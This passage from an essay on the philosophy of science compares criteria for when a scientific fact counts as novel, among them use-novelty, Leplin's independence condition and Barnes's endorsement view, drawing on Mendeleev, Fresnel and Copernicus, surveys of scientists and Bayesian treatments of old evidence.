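Worrall admitted in 1985, in a passage Mayo quotes, that considering how a theorist reached a theory threatened to make support "a dangerously unclear and subjectivist notion". He thought then that historians could avoid this by studying documents, notes and letters, without having to explore anyone's mind. That may work for a scientist who left a clear record of each step, but the case of Lavoisier suggests that such scientists are rare.

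### Using a fact without noticing

Documents also record only what the theorist was aware of doing. Someone who knows a result may drop an idea because it seems unpromising, without realising that it seems so because it conflicts with the result. She writes nothing down, and if a colleague asks her later, she will honestly say that the result played no part. This possibility led Gardner to ask what the theorist knew instead of what she used.

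Of the uses of evidence that Mayo lists, letting a known result limit the ideas one considers is especially easy to overlook. A theorist would almost certainly notice putting a measured number into an equation or writing an exception into her theory.

This may explain why Worrall and Giere disagreed about whether Fresnel used the pattern of bands beside a straight edge. Worrall held that we don't need to know anything about Fresnel's psyche, because Fresnel's prize essay clearly sets out how he developed his theory. Giere was talking about models that Fresnel would have refused to consider, which a prize essay does not normally list. Each could be right about the part of Fresnel's reasoning he was considering.

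### An invented case

Imagine that experimenters drop steel balls into dry sand and find that it takes 16 times as much energy to make a crater twice as wide. A geologist named Ruth reads their paper. A year later she publishes a theory that the energy of an impact goes into lifting sand out of the crater.

Her derivation is short. She assumes that craters of all sizes have the same shape, so a crater twice as wide is also twice as deep, and the impact has to remove eight times as much sand. It also has to lift the sand twice as high, which makes 8 × 2 = 16 times the energy. With E for the energy and D for the width of the crater,

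E ∝ D³ × D = D⁴

Ruth says that she had read the experimenters' paper but that it played no part in her thinking. Her derivation doesn't mention it.

However, another derivation is just as tidy. If the energy goes into breaking the ground apart, eight times as much ground needs only eight times as much energy, and

E ∝ D³

If the experimenters had found a factor of 8, Ruth could have published this derivation, and it would not have mentioned their result either. Perhaps she did think of this derivation first and lost interest for no reason she could name. She would then have used the result without knowing it. Her published argument would be the same, and she would still deny having used the result.

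Under the original criterion, we cannot tell whether the factor of 16 supports Ruth's theory. Douglas and Magnus suggest that in doubtful cases we can presume that the scientist accommodated the fact and give it whatever weight accommodated facts deserve. That is reasonable for people who think accommodated facts deserve a fair amount of weight. But it would be unfair to Ruth if she is right about her own thinking and if, as Worrall holds, accommodated facts give no support to a core theory.

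### What the theory needed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall came to ask whether scientists needed a fact to construct a theory, and in 2001 he and Eric Scerri wrote that a fact is novel if some path to the theory does not presuppose it. Alai calls this essential use-novelty. On this view, it doesn't matter what Ruth was thinking. The physicist who searched for equations that fitted Mercury's orbit did use the orbit, but Einstein's route to the equations shows that she didn't need to. The orbit therefore supports the equations whichever physicist proposed them.

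To answer Musgrave in general, Worrall considers how two scientists could arrive at the same theory. He argues that they could not start from rival core theories, because any specific theory implies the core it came from and rival cores contradict each other. So they must share a core, and the question is whether that core gives a reason to choose a particular value for a free parameter.

Sometimes a theory's core gives a reason for a specific assumption, and one scientist sees the reason while another misses it and uses data instead. Worrall says the data support the core equally in both cases, though only the first scientist has shown this. If the core gives no such reason, both scientists need data, unless one of them makes a lucky guess.

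The philosopher Peter Urbach worried about lucky guesses. Suppose a physicist guesses that sodium light has a wavelength of 589 nanometres, and the two-slit experiment proves her right. She did not use the measurement, so it seems that the measurement should support the wave theory in her case, but not in the case of a colleague who calculates the wavelength from it. Worrall replies that her correct guess does not count in favour of the wave theory, because she has not shown that the theory gives any reason to expect 589 nanometres.

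His reply seems right, but his definition does not exclude guesses, because someone who guesses a specific theory has also developed it independently of the fact. In principle, someone could guess any theory, so if guesses counted as paths, every fact would be novel for every theory that implied it. A path to a theory must therefore consist of reasons for accepting it.

Ruth needs a reason to think that the energy goes into lifting sand rather than breaking up the ground. Her reason is that grains of dry sand don't stick together, so breaking them apart should take very little energy. If this reason is good enough, the factor of 16 supports her theory whatever happened on her way to work, even if she lied about it. If it isn't, her general idea that the energy goes into making a hole doesn't tell her whether the energy lifts the sand or breaks up the ground, and only the factor of 16 can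 settle that. The factor of 16 would then give her theory conditional support at most, even though it appears nowhere in her derivation.

So a derivation that doesn't use a fact as a premise shows very little until we know why each of its premises was chosen. The premise most worth questioning may be unstated. Much of the energy of a real impact warms the sand, and Ruth's argument works only if the share that goes into lifting sand is the same in small impacts as in large ones. If the only reason to believe this is that it gives a factor of 16, the argument depends on that result after all, through an assumption most readers would not notice.

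Other geologists can look for such gaps without asking Ruth anything, which is a great advantage, but only because her theory is simple and mathematical. Douglas and Magnus likewise point out that Worrall's test needs a theory with a clear mathematical structure and identifiable parameters. Carrier describes a similar attempt by Gerard Radnitzky, who in 1979 proposed asking what anyone would need to construct a theory instead of how someone constructed it. Carrier objects that this gives clear answers only at the extremes, since nobody can have needed a fact that was still unknown, and scientists usually do need data to fix a parameter. People argue about the known facts in between, and Carrier thinks this approach doesn't help with those.

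Lavoisier's theory illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether a theory needed a particular fact. A chemist who didn't know that metals gain weight when heated might still have reached it, perhaps by starting from the gases that calces give off. To find out, we would have to imagine a chemist who knew everything else Lavoisier knew and work out what she would have concluded. Historians disagree about what Lavoisier himself was thinking, so they are unlikely to agree on that.

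Hudson (2007), in *What's Really at Issue with Novel Predictions?*, criticises Worrall's defence of what he calls "timeless" predictivism and argues for a "historicized" kind, in which the history counts. In an earlier dispute with Mayo, he had argued that using data to construct a hypothesis gives at least an initial reason to be suspicious of it. If Ruth's old notebook showed that she had tried the breaking theory, got a factor of 8 and crossed it out, her colleagues would have good reason to look at her premises again. Worrall could agree, since people overlook weak premises and they could use the notebook to decide where to look. But if they found that her reason for choosing lifting was sound, the notebook would no longer matter.

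### Leplin's reconstruction

Having dismissed the theorist's intentions, Leplin needed a definition of novelty that did not mention them. His independence condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, concerns a "minimally adequate reconstruction" of the reasoning that leads to a theory. This is a valid deduction of the theory's basic hypotheses from background assumptions that people have independent reason to accept. Its premises must also be as weak and simple as possible, so that weakening or simplifying them any further would make the deduction fail. A result meets the condition if at least one such reconstruction does not cite it, even in a general form. (Leplin also required that no rival theory gives people a good reason to expect the result.)

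This rules out lucky guesses, because a guess is not a deduction from assumptions that people have reason to accept. It also handles cases where theorists mention more facts than they need. If Ruth had cited the factor of 16 in passing, a minimal reconstruction would leave it out, and the result could still be novel.

Richard Healey objected in 2001 that a result can get back in as part of a weaker premise. Ruth's argument for lifting makes it easy to see how. Leaving aside the shape of the crater, it has two premises:

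1. The energy goes either into lifting the sand or into breaking it apart.
2. Breaking dry sand apart takes almost no energy.

It follows that the energy goes into lifting. But the factor of 16 could do the same job as the second premise, because breaking would have given a factor of 8. She can therefore replace the second premise with this one:

2*. Either breaking dry sand apart takes almost no energy, or a crater twice as wide takes 16 times the energy.

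The deduction still works, because each half of the new premise is enough to rule out breaking. The new premise is weaker than the old one, because it can be true when the old one is false. Ruth's original argument was therefore not minimal, and the weaker version mentions the factor of 16. That mention counts against the result's novelty, although her original argument worked without it. Healey suggested that this might be possible for any result and theory, in which case no result would meet Leplin's condition.

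The obvious reply is that the new premise mentions the result without relying on it. People usually believe an "either–or" statement only because they believe one half of it. If Ruth accepts the new premise because of what she knows about sand, her acceptance doesn't depend on the other half. This reply seems correct, but it changes the test. We now need to know which facts the premises mention and also what evidence people have for those premises.

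### What did the theorist rely on when vouching for the theory?

If novelty depends on endorsement, as Barnes proposed, the important question is why Ruth endorsed her theory, not how she thought of it.

One of his arguments imagines a randomly generated theory, which nobody designed to fit any data. Two scientists have the same data, but only one thinks the theory probable enough to endorse. The theory implies a new result, which turns out to be true. An onlooker now has some reason to think that the scientist who endorsed the theory knew something the other did not. The difference between the two scientists cannot lie in how they built the theory, because neither of them built it.

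On this view, novelty is again relative to a person, because a fact is novel in relation to whoever endorsed the theory. But Musgrave's objection has less force here, because Barnes is mainly concerned with people who treat other scientists' opinions as evidence. It is not absurd for them to trust two scientists to different degrees when the two recommend the same theory for different reasons. People who assess a theory entirely for themselves have no use for this kind of novelty.

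To judge Ruth's case, Barnes would need to know how confident she would have been in the theory if she had never read the experimenters' paper. The factor of 16 is novel in relation to her only if her knowledge of sand alone would have led her to defend the theory.

Endorsements are public, so they are often easier to date than private thoughts. If a scientist defends a theory in print before an experiment, there is clear evidence that the result did not persuade her. But Ruth read the paper before she had a theory to defend, and no document can show what she would have said if she hadn't read it. Her colleagues could ask whether her reasons justify her confidence, but if they know enough to judge that, they can probably judge the theory themselves and hardly need her endorsement.

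She could also be wrong about what made her confident in the theory, just as she could be wrong about how she built it. Perhaps the factor of 16 convinced her, and she thought of the loose grains afterwards, while looking for something to put in the paper. Her derivation would then give a good reason for believing the theory, but not the reason she believed it. This would matter to Barnes but not to Worrall.

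| Criterion | What we need to know about Ruth's theory | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Use-novelty | Which ideas she considered, and why she dropped the others | Ruth, if she noticed and remembers |
| Essential use-novelty | Whether there is a good reason to choose lifting apart from the factor of 16 | Other geologists, from the published argument |
| Leplin's independence condition | Whether the weakest acceptable premises mention the factor of 16 | Anyone who can follow the logic, with geologists to judge the premises |
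| Barnes's endorsement novelty | How confident she would have been without the factor of 16 | Ruth, though others can judge the reasons she gives |

A derivation can be genuine even if it comes after the fact. Ruth's theory also implies that a crater's width depends on gravity, because lifting sand takes less energy where gravity is weaker. On the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on earth, the same impact should make a crater about 1.57 times as wide (the fourth root of 6). If the energy instead went into breaking the ground apart, gravity would make no difference.

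Suppose that astronauts repeat the experiment on the moon and find craters 1.57 times as wide. Nobody knew this when Ruth published, so we can tell that she didn't use it without asking how she reached her theory. The new result also gives geologists a reason to choose lifting that doesn't depend on the factor of 16, so they can now derive that factor without presupposing it. But if the loose grains were not a good enough reason to choose lifting by themselves, Ruth cannot claim both results as support for her general idea that the energy goes into making the hole. Geologists need one result to choose between lifting and breaking, so only the other supports the general idea.

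## Have scientists given more weight to novel facts?

Philosophers on both sides have appealed to history. If good scientists gave extra credit to facts that a theory had predicted, that would be some evidence that such facts deserve it, though the scientists could have been wrong. Evidence of how scientists weighed these facts comes mostly from prize citations, textbooks, journal articles and letters. The most disputed case is the periodic table.

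### What Mendeleev predicted

By the late 1860s chemists knew about sixty elements and had estimated the atomic weight of each, which is roughly how heavy its atoms are compared with hydrogen's. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in order of atomic weight and found that similar ones recurred at intervals, a regularity he called the periodic law. Some stretches fitted the pattern only if he left gaps, which he took to belong to undiscovered elements. In 1871 he named three of these elements after the known ones he expected them to resemble.

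| Mendeleev's name | Discovered as | Atomic weight, predicted in 1869 | Atomic weight, modern | Atomic volume, predicted in 1870 | Atomic volume, modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 45 | 45.0 | 15 | 15 |
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 70 (later 72) | 72.6 | 13 | 13.6 |

(An element's atomic volume is its atomic weight divided by its density.)

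The French chemist Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He measured its density as 4.7 grams per cubic centimetre, but Mendeleev had predicted about 6. According to Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, de Boisbaudran learned of the prediction, realised that sodium had contaminated his sample, and measured again, this time getting 5.935.

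Mendeleev also made many worse predictions, which Scerri and Worrall (2001) set beside the famous ones in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*. He expected gallium's melting point to lie between those of indium and aluminium, but it melts at 30°C, far below both. In 1904 he predicted that the ether was made of an element much lighter than hydrogen. He took four of the noble gases, leaving out neon, and noticed that the ratios between their weights grew as the gases got lighter (xenon to krypton 1.56, krypton to argon 2.15, argon to helium 9.5). He guessed that the next ratio would be 23.6, which gave an atomic weight of 0.17 for his "newtonium", an element that does not exist. In a list of nine predictions that took longer to settle, including the ether element, five succeeded and four failed.

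Mendeleev also argued that the accepted atomic weights of some known elements were wrong. The historian Stephen Brush calls these claims contrapredictions. Chemists calculated an atomic weight by multiplying an element's combining weight, which they could measure, by its valence, which they often had to infer. Beryllium's combining weight was about 4.7. Chemists who gave it a valence of three got an atomic weight of about 14, which put it next to nitrogen, an element it does not resemble. Mendeleev argued for a valence of two and a weight of 9.4, which put it between lithium and boron. Later work on beryllium chloride gas confirmed the lower figure without relying on the table. He also doubled uranium's weight from 120 to 240, close to the modern figure of 238.

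Mendeleev was wrong about tellurium's atomic weight. In his conclusions of 1869, reproduced in Le Moyne College's *Dmitrii Mendeleev (1834-1907)*, he wrote that it had to lie between 123 and 126 and "cannot be 128". The modern value is 127.6, yet chemists who set out to check his figure at first got results of about 124 to 126. This is a reason to be a little wary whenever a second measurement moves towards a prediction, as it did with gallium's density, although the second measurement of gallium has held up.

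### Did the new elements win chemists over?

In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher argued that chemists doubted Mendeleev until two of the elements he had predicted, gallium and scandium, were discovered, and that they then took it for granted that someone would find the third. Mendeleev's table of 1871 contained 62 elements, and the two discoveries raised the total to 64. Maher reasoned that two more elements could not have changed so many minds unless chemists were impressed that Mendeleev had predicted them. Peter Lipton agreed, writing that "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". Both pointed out that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after the second discovery and before the third.

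Scerri and Worrall found that the medal's citation doesn't mention any new element. It praises the "marvellous regularity" with which the properties of the seven elements from lithium to fluorine recur in the seven from sodium to chlorine. Mendeleev also shared the award with the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had not used it to predict new elements. If the Society had cared mainly about the predictions, it would have had little reason to include Meyer. This is better evidence than the citation's wording, since a citation for two people would naturally focus on what both had done. A later award is harder to interpret. According to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, John Newlands received the medal in 1887 for his own periodic arrangement. But he had also predicted an element of weight 73, and his medal came a year after germanium was discovered.

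The regularity that the Society praised was also better evidence than the word "accommodation" suggests. The measured weights fixed the order of the elements from lithium to chlorine, so Mendeleev could choose only how many places to count before starting a new row. The resemblance between lithium and sodium sets that number at seven. Six more resemblances then follow, from beryllium and magnesium to fluorine and chlorine, and he could not adjust them. By Worrall's standard they should count in full, although every chemist already knew the elements. Further down the table the rows get longer, and Mendeleev had to leave gaps and move elements, so more of the fit there came from his choices.

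Scerri and Worrall point out that de Boisbaudran could have found gallium in 1868, since he didn't use the periodic table to find it. They say it would be "frankly bizarre" if gallium would then have supported the table much less. That seems right, but their argument is about what chemists should have thought and doesn't show what they did think.

Brush collected the fullest evidence about what scientists thought. In 1996 he reported on journals and textbooks from the late nineteenth century and concluded that the periodic law attracted little attention until the discovery of gallium. He also thought that chemists gave more credit for a predicted element than for a known one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" He got that figure by dividing 62 known elements by two predictions. Yet when he ranked chemists' reasons for accepting the law, he put the known elements first, the corrected atomic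 weights second and the new elements third.

Scerri and Worrall find these claims hard to combine, but the ranking and the extra credit are at least compatible. If a known element counts for *a* and a predicted one for *p*, Brush needs *p* to be greater than *a* and 2*p* to be less than 62*a*, so a prediction could count for anything between one and 31 known elements. But if the known elements together counted for more, the law should have attracted plenty of interest before 1875, as Scerri and Worrall say. Brush could reply that attention is different from support, and that a newly discovered element attracts more attention than sixty familiar ones.

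His counts are inconclusive. Of 244 textbooks published in America, Britain, France and Germany between 1871 and 1890, 76 mention the periodic law, and 43 of those mention the successful predictions. Of 197 journal articles that mention the law, 132 do not mention the predictions. Scerri and Worrall think it would be strange for authors to omit what had persuaded them. However, the counts start in 1871, four years before the first prediction was confirmed. Of the 32 textbooks that presented the law in 1886–1890, 24 mentioned the predictions, a large share given that they concerned only three of the more than sixty elements in the table.

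In Schindler's breakdown of the articles that discussed the table around the time of each discovery, 15 of 27 mentioned gallium, 13 of 21 scandium and 7 of 26 germanium. He points out that most of the 74 articles mention none of the discoveries, but that majority is entirely due to the germanium articles. Perhaps chemists had found other uses for the table by 1886, or perhaps, as Maher would say, they had come to expect the element.

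At least one prominent chemist, William Crookes, valued both successful predictions and already known facts as evidence. In 1877 he wrote that the discovery of gallium showed the value of Mendeleev's theory, because foreseeing unobserved phenomena is a mark of real science. In the same article he wrote that resemblances among long-known elements "lend a powerful support" to the theory. He was also waiting anxiously for the discovery of eka-silicon because it would shed light on the theory, so gallium had not settled the question for him.

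Schindler agrees that neither the medal nor the counts show a preference for predictions, but he thinks one is shown by the contrapredictions, Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights. Nobody knew in 1869 whether beryllium's weight would turn out as Mendeleev said, so the corrected figure was temporally novel even though the element was familiar. Schindler seems right to class these corrections as novel, and they were riskier than the predictions of new elements because they contradicted values that chemists already accepted. Mendeleev considered the beryllium correction as important to the history of the periodic law as the discovery of scandium, but he was not a neutral judge of why his own theory succeeded.

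According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes argues that only the predicted evidence could confirm for chemists the background beliefs behind Mendeleev's confidence. Mendeleev treated the periodic law as a strict law of nature, whereas Meyer had warned that it would be rash to change accepted atomic weights on so uncertain a basis. The known elements fitted Meyer's table about as well as Mendeleev's, so they gave no reason to prefer Mendeleev's boldness to Meyer's caution.

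On balance, the record supports a modest version of Brush's view. Chemists paid disproportionate attention to the few new elements, but they probably accepted the periodic table mainly because it fit the elements already known.

### Fresnel's white spot

Poisson's prediction from Fresnel's theory of light had as strong a claim as any to extra credit for surprise. According to the theory, when a round disc blocks part of a beam of parallel light, the centre of its shadow is about as bright as if the disc were not there. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from any given point on the line through its centre, so light waves that bend round the edge reach that line in step and reinforce one another. The prediction is the same for any wavelength, so Fresnel had nothing to adjust.

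The theory has an equally odd consequence for a round hole of radius *a* in a screen. At a distance *z* behind the centre of the hole, the brightness is

I = 4I₀ sin²(πa² / 2λz)

where I₀ is the brightness with no screen and λ is the wavelength. With sodium light and a hole 1 mm across, the centre should be dark 21 cm behind the screen and four times as bright as the open beam at 42 cm. Experiments confirmed that such dark spots exist.

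In 1989 Worrall examined what the prize commission had written about Fresnel's essay. He found no sign that the judges gave the white spot, which Arago had confirmed by experiment, more weight than the long-known bands beside the shadow of a straight edge. If anything, they gave the bands more weight.

This is evidence against the view that scientists always prefer temporally novel facts. Schindler argues that it is also awkward for Worrall, who holds that the two results deserved equal credit. But the judges may have had other reasons to dwell on the bands. Supporters of the rival theory, that light consists of particles, had long struggled to explain them. The competition was also about diffraction, so the judges' main task was to assess Fresnel's account of the bands.

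### Starlight against Mercury

The bending of starlight impressed Popper enormously, but apparently it did not impress physicists in the same way. Brush argued in 1989 that they gave it no extra credit for being new over the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar studies by Brush on Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrified gas in space and on the revival of the big bang theory. But Brush described Mendeleev's case as the first he had found in which scientists gave substantial weight to a prediction because it came in advance.

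A physicist in 1919 could reasonably have thought Mercury's orbit was better evidence for general relativity than the eclipse results. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain the orbit in other ways and failed, but nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of the eclipse results. The observations of Mercury also went back many years, while the new evidence came from a few photographs taken during one eclipse. A new fact can therefore be weaker evidence than an old one for reasons unrelated to how the theory was built.

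### Were the early Copernicans just lucky?

Kepler and Galileo had both accepted Copernicus's system by 1600, about a decade before the telescope gave them new evidence. Many historians and philosophers think the two men had no good reason to accept it, because astronomers could also derive every major known fact about the sky from an earth-centred system. On this view, the Copernicans were right by luck.

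The philosopher Vincenzo Crupi disagrees, in a chapter of Frigg, Alexander and colleagues' *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025). He revives an argument that Lakatos and Zahar made in 1975, when they claimed that facts known for centuries supported Copernicus more than Ptolemy. Neil Thomason had objected in 1992 that Copernicus was trying to explain many of these facts, so they were not novel by Zahar's own definition. Crupi therefore leaves out what Copernicus was trying to do. On his definition, a fact F strongly supports a theory T if three conditions hold:

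- F follows from T together with some other observed facts, E.
- F does not follow from T alone.
- E and F are logically independent.

The theory must let astronomers infer one observation from another. For the facts Crupi considers, a bare earth-centred theory fails the first condition, while a complete one, with every epicycle specified, fails the second because its makers have already built those facts into it.

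Crupi lists nine facts that were already known but count as novel for Copernicus's theory. One is that Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the sun, because their orbits lie inside the earth's. Another is that Saturn appears to move backwards more often than Jupiter, and Jupiter more often than Mars. An outer planet appears to move backwards when the earth overtakes it, and the earth overtakes slower planets more often. If a planet takes T years to go round the sun, the earth overtakes it every T/(T − 1) years, which is 2.14 years for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn.

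Four of the nine facts on Crupi's list amount to only two connections. He derives how often the outer planets move backwards from how often they line up with the sun, then counts the reverse derivation as another success. He does the same for Mercury and Venus.

Tycho Brahe's system is a more serious problem. In the 1580s he proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. Crupi treats this as a detailed version of Ptolemy's theory, because each planet follows the same path around the earth in both. But a follower of Tycho could say that the core of Tycho's theory is that the planets circle the sun. All nine facts would then follow from it, as they do from Copernicus's theory, since the planets have the same motions relative to the earth in both systems. The known facts gave Kepler and Galileo a good reason to believe that the planets circle the sun, but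 not that the earth moves.

The letters and books Crupi cites are still good evidence of what these astronomers valued. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius wrote that Copernicus's success was no surprise, because a clever person can derive true conclusions from false premises. Kepler rejected this argument in 1596. He said that a Copernican could argue forwards and backwards and "infer one phenomenon from another", which he took as a sign of truth. Galileo wrote in 1614 that Copernicus's reasons and his own telescope observations made him certain of Copernicus's view. Kepler and Galileo evidently gave great weight to old facts.

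Crupi raises an objection to his own view. Aristarchus had proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, when most of these facts were already known. If the facts supported it so strongly, why did Greek astronomers reject it? Crupi favours the historian Lucio Russo's answer that some of them didn't. Russo finds traces of a lost sun-centred astronomy in Roman authors such as Seneca, who wrote that planets only seem to move backwards. Most historians do not accept this, and the evidence is thin. But the puzzle arises only if scientists generally accept the better-supported theory, and Greek astronomers may have misjudged the evidence.

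### Asking people directly

Historical documents show what a few scientists chose to write down. Researchers have recently begun to ask larger groups of people.

Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, recruited 101 adults online and told them about a patient who sees two doctors. One doctor diagnoses "Ebrosis" from the symptoms and correctly predicts that three particular tests out of a routine set of twenty will come back positive. The other diagnoses "Morinus" only after seeing the same results. Participants rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their answers.

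On average, participants favoured the doctor who predicted. The difference in reliability was clear (p = 0.003; if there were no real preference, a gap at least this large would arise about three times in a thousand). The difference between the diagnoses was less certain, with p = 0.068 on one standard test and 0.019 on another. When participants explained their probability ratings, 29 preferred the prediction, 13 preferred the accommodation and 59 had no preference. Many of the 29 thought that a correct prediction showed expertise. Several of the 13 trusted a doctor who waited for the results, or suspected the doctor who predicted of looking for confirmation.

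The design makes it hard to say why people preferred the prediction. Predictivists compare a theory that predicted the results with the same theory proposed afterwards, but here the doctors offer different theories. Participants also learn from the prediction that Ebrosis should produce the three positive results, but they aren't told whether Morinus should. They could reasonably prefer Ebrosis for that reason, regardless of which doctor spoke first. Strittmatter and colleagues recommend a version in which both doctors reach the same diagnosis.

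Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science for *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. All had a doctorate or were studying for one, and he recruited them through mailing lists, social media and heads of department. He asked which was better evidence for a theory: known phenomena that it explains, new phenomena that it correctly predicts, or neither.

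| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena, correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| They count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena, explained | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

More natural scientists chose new phenomena than either other answer, contrary to what the studies of Fresnel and Einstein would suggest. But they may not be a majority of natural scientists overall. Even a random sample of 214 people would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, and these respondents were volunteers. Social scientists may value prediction less because their subject offers fewer chances to make reliable predictions. Schindler also suggests that they may be wrong to value it less.

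The wording also doesn't show which kind of novelty the respondents had in mind. Schindler deliberately did not say whether the theorist had used the known phenomena to build the theory. Someone who agreed entirely with Worrall could choose the new phenomena, because the theorist cannot have used them but might have used the known ones. Other answers fit this reading. About 60 percent of natural scientists agreed that ad hoc hypotheses lack independent support, though only 26 percent said that scientists should never use them. To separate the two kinds of novelty, a survey would have to ask about a known fact that the theorist clearly had not used.

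### From what scientists value to what they should value

Scerri and Worrall say their account describes how scientists ought to judge evidence. They expect experts to agree with it, and attribute any special excitement about predictions to psychology. They quote the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who helped develop a particle classification scheme that led to the discovery of a new particle. Ne'eman thought that the scheme would have been just as good if experimenters had found the particle first, but that people are in awe of a prophecy that comes true.

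He may be right, but this explanation is too convenient if philosophers apply it to every scientist who disagrees with them. Schindler makes a fair point that philosophers who rely on historical cases cannot dismiss surveys as irrelevant. Scientists have a lot of practice at judging theories, so if most of them care about something, it is worth finding out why.

But even if every chemist in 1880 had given gallium more weight than all the known elements together, the textbooks would look much the same whatever the reason. The chemists might have seen that nobody could have fitted the table to an undiscovered element. Or they might have been carried away by the news, or have overlooked how many of Mendeleev's other predictions were failing or untested.

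## Does novelty add support, or only signal some other merit?

If the chemists of 1880 were right to give gallium extra weight, the prediction itself may have added support, or it may have been a sign of some other merit. Philosophers call the first view strong predictivism and the second weak predictivism.

If strong predictivism is true, someone who knows everything relevant about a theory, its evidence and its background still needs to ask whether the theory predicted the evidence. Under weak predictivism she doesn't, because she can already see whatever merit the prediction would have signalled.

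Weak predictivism avoids the objection that history, which changes neither the theory nor the evidence, cannot affect support. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, replies that someone judging the theory can count the fact that it made a prediction as further evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White called weak predictivism uncontroversial.

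The strong view that temporal novelty itself adds support is hard to defend, but temporal novelty is a fairly reliable sign that nobody fitted the theory to the fact. Heuristic novelty is a less reliable sign, because theorists often try to explain a fact without using it to build the theory, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

Use-novelty began as the extreme view that a fact used to build a theory cannot support it at all. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out an absurd consequence. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a hundred facts, and its author then modifies it to accommodate one more while keeping the rest. She has designed the new version to fit all 101 facts, so on this view it has no support, even though it is plainly better than the old one.

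On Worrall's account of essential use-novelty, the merit itself is that the theory did not need the fact. Whether the theorist used the fact is only a sign of that merit. Essential use-novelty therefore belongs in neither group, and the encyclopedia classes Worrall as a weak predictivist about use.

### Keynes and Howson on prior grounds

Keynes thought that people credit prediction with support that comes from earlier knowledge. If someone proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, he argued, it "commonly means that there is some ground for it" in what was already known. A hypothesis made to fit the data may have no other ground. In that case the first hypothesis is better supported, but only because of the earlier knowledge. If it was merely a guess, Keynes thought that proposing it first added nothing.

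Some numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose a theory T has a probability of 0.1 and entails a fact e, which would have a 0.2 chance of being true if the theory were false. When people learn that e is true, the theory's probability becomes

P(T | e) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

Suppose a second theory also entails e but had less support beforehand, with a probability of 0.02. The same calculation raises that probability to only about 0.09. Yet the fact supports both theories equally, because it multiplies the odds on each by five. Anyone who looks only at the final probabilities might think it supports the first theory more.

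Howson turned this into an argument about free parameters. For example, two rival core theories might each start with a probability of 0.1. The first entails a certain result. The second has a parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives that result, so the version with that value has a probability of 0.01. The result rules out the other nine versions and multiplies the probabilities of the first theory and the remaining version by the same factor, so the first theory is still ten times as probable as that version. If the result had a 0.2 chance of occurring with both cores false, the probability of the first theory rises from 0.1 to 0.37 and that of the second core falls from 0.1 to 0.037.

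The theory that predicted the result is now better supported than the theory that accommodated it, but the order of events doesn't explain the difference. A supporter of the second theory who guessed the right value in advance would still have started from a probability of 0.01.

This explains well why a theory that predicted a fact often ends up more probable than a *different* theory that accommodated it. It explains less about the two investment advisers, who offer the same theory word for word. A client who can examine the grounds for that theory has no reason to care which adviser it came from, but a client who can't examine them learns something from the first adviser's timing, since people seldom stake their reputations on a theory without some reason for it. This follows from Keynes's own premise, so his argument gives outsiders a good reason to accept weak predictivism, even though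 he rejected the strong kind.

### The problem of old evidence

The calculation that gave 0.36 assumed that people were learning the fact for the first time. If they are already certain of it, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true, and the result is

P(T | e) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory if learning it raises the theory's probability. Evidence that is already certain can't raise it. By 1915 astronomers had been sure for decades of the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's perihelion, so on this account the anomaly gave general relativity no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

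The formula treats successful predictions like facts known beforehand once people have accepted them, so this result doesn't vindicate Popper's demand for unknown facts. Once physicists were certain that starlight bends near the sun, that fact also had a probability of 1, and by the formula it no longer gave general relativity any support.

In 1984 Howson proposed a repair. To judge how well a known fact supports a theory, we should use the probabilities people would have had if they had not known it. In the example, we go back to the 0.2 chance and get 0.36 again. We do this for every fact, so it makes no difference when anyone discovered the fact or whether the theorist used it.

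Worrall doubts that the repair makes coherent sense, because it depends on what someone would have believed if she had not known the fact "but all else remained the same", and other things would have had to differ too. If nobody had known about Mercury's anomaly, Le Verrier would have had no reason to propose Vulcan, and Einstein would have had one less reason to abandon his draft theory. Astronomers would also have had to be unaware of the observations from which anyone could work out the anomaly.

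Howson's repair requires an estimate of how likely the anomaly would have seemed if general relativity were false. If the estimate is 0.2, the theory's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.36, and if it is 0.02, the probability rises to 0.85. It is hard to say what would make one estimate right and the other wrong. Howson seems correct that a known fact can support a theory, but his method gives only a rough idea of how much.

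### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher thought he had a case in which prediction makes a difference even though the theory and the evidence stay the same. Someone tosses a normal-looking coin 99 times and gets a seemingly random mixture of heads and tails. A subject who has watched the tosses lists the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In a second version, the subject writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, again with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 turn out to be correct.

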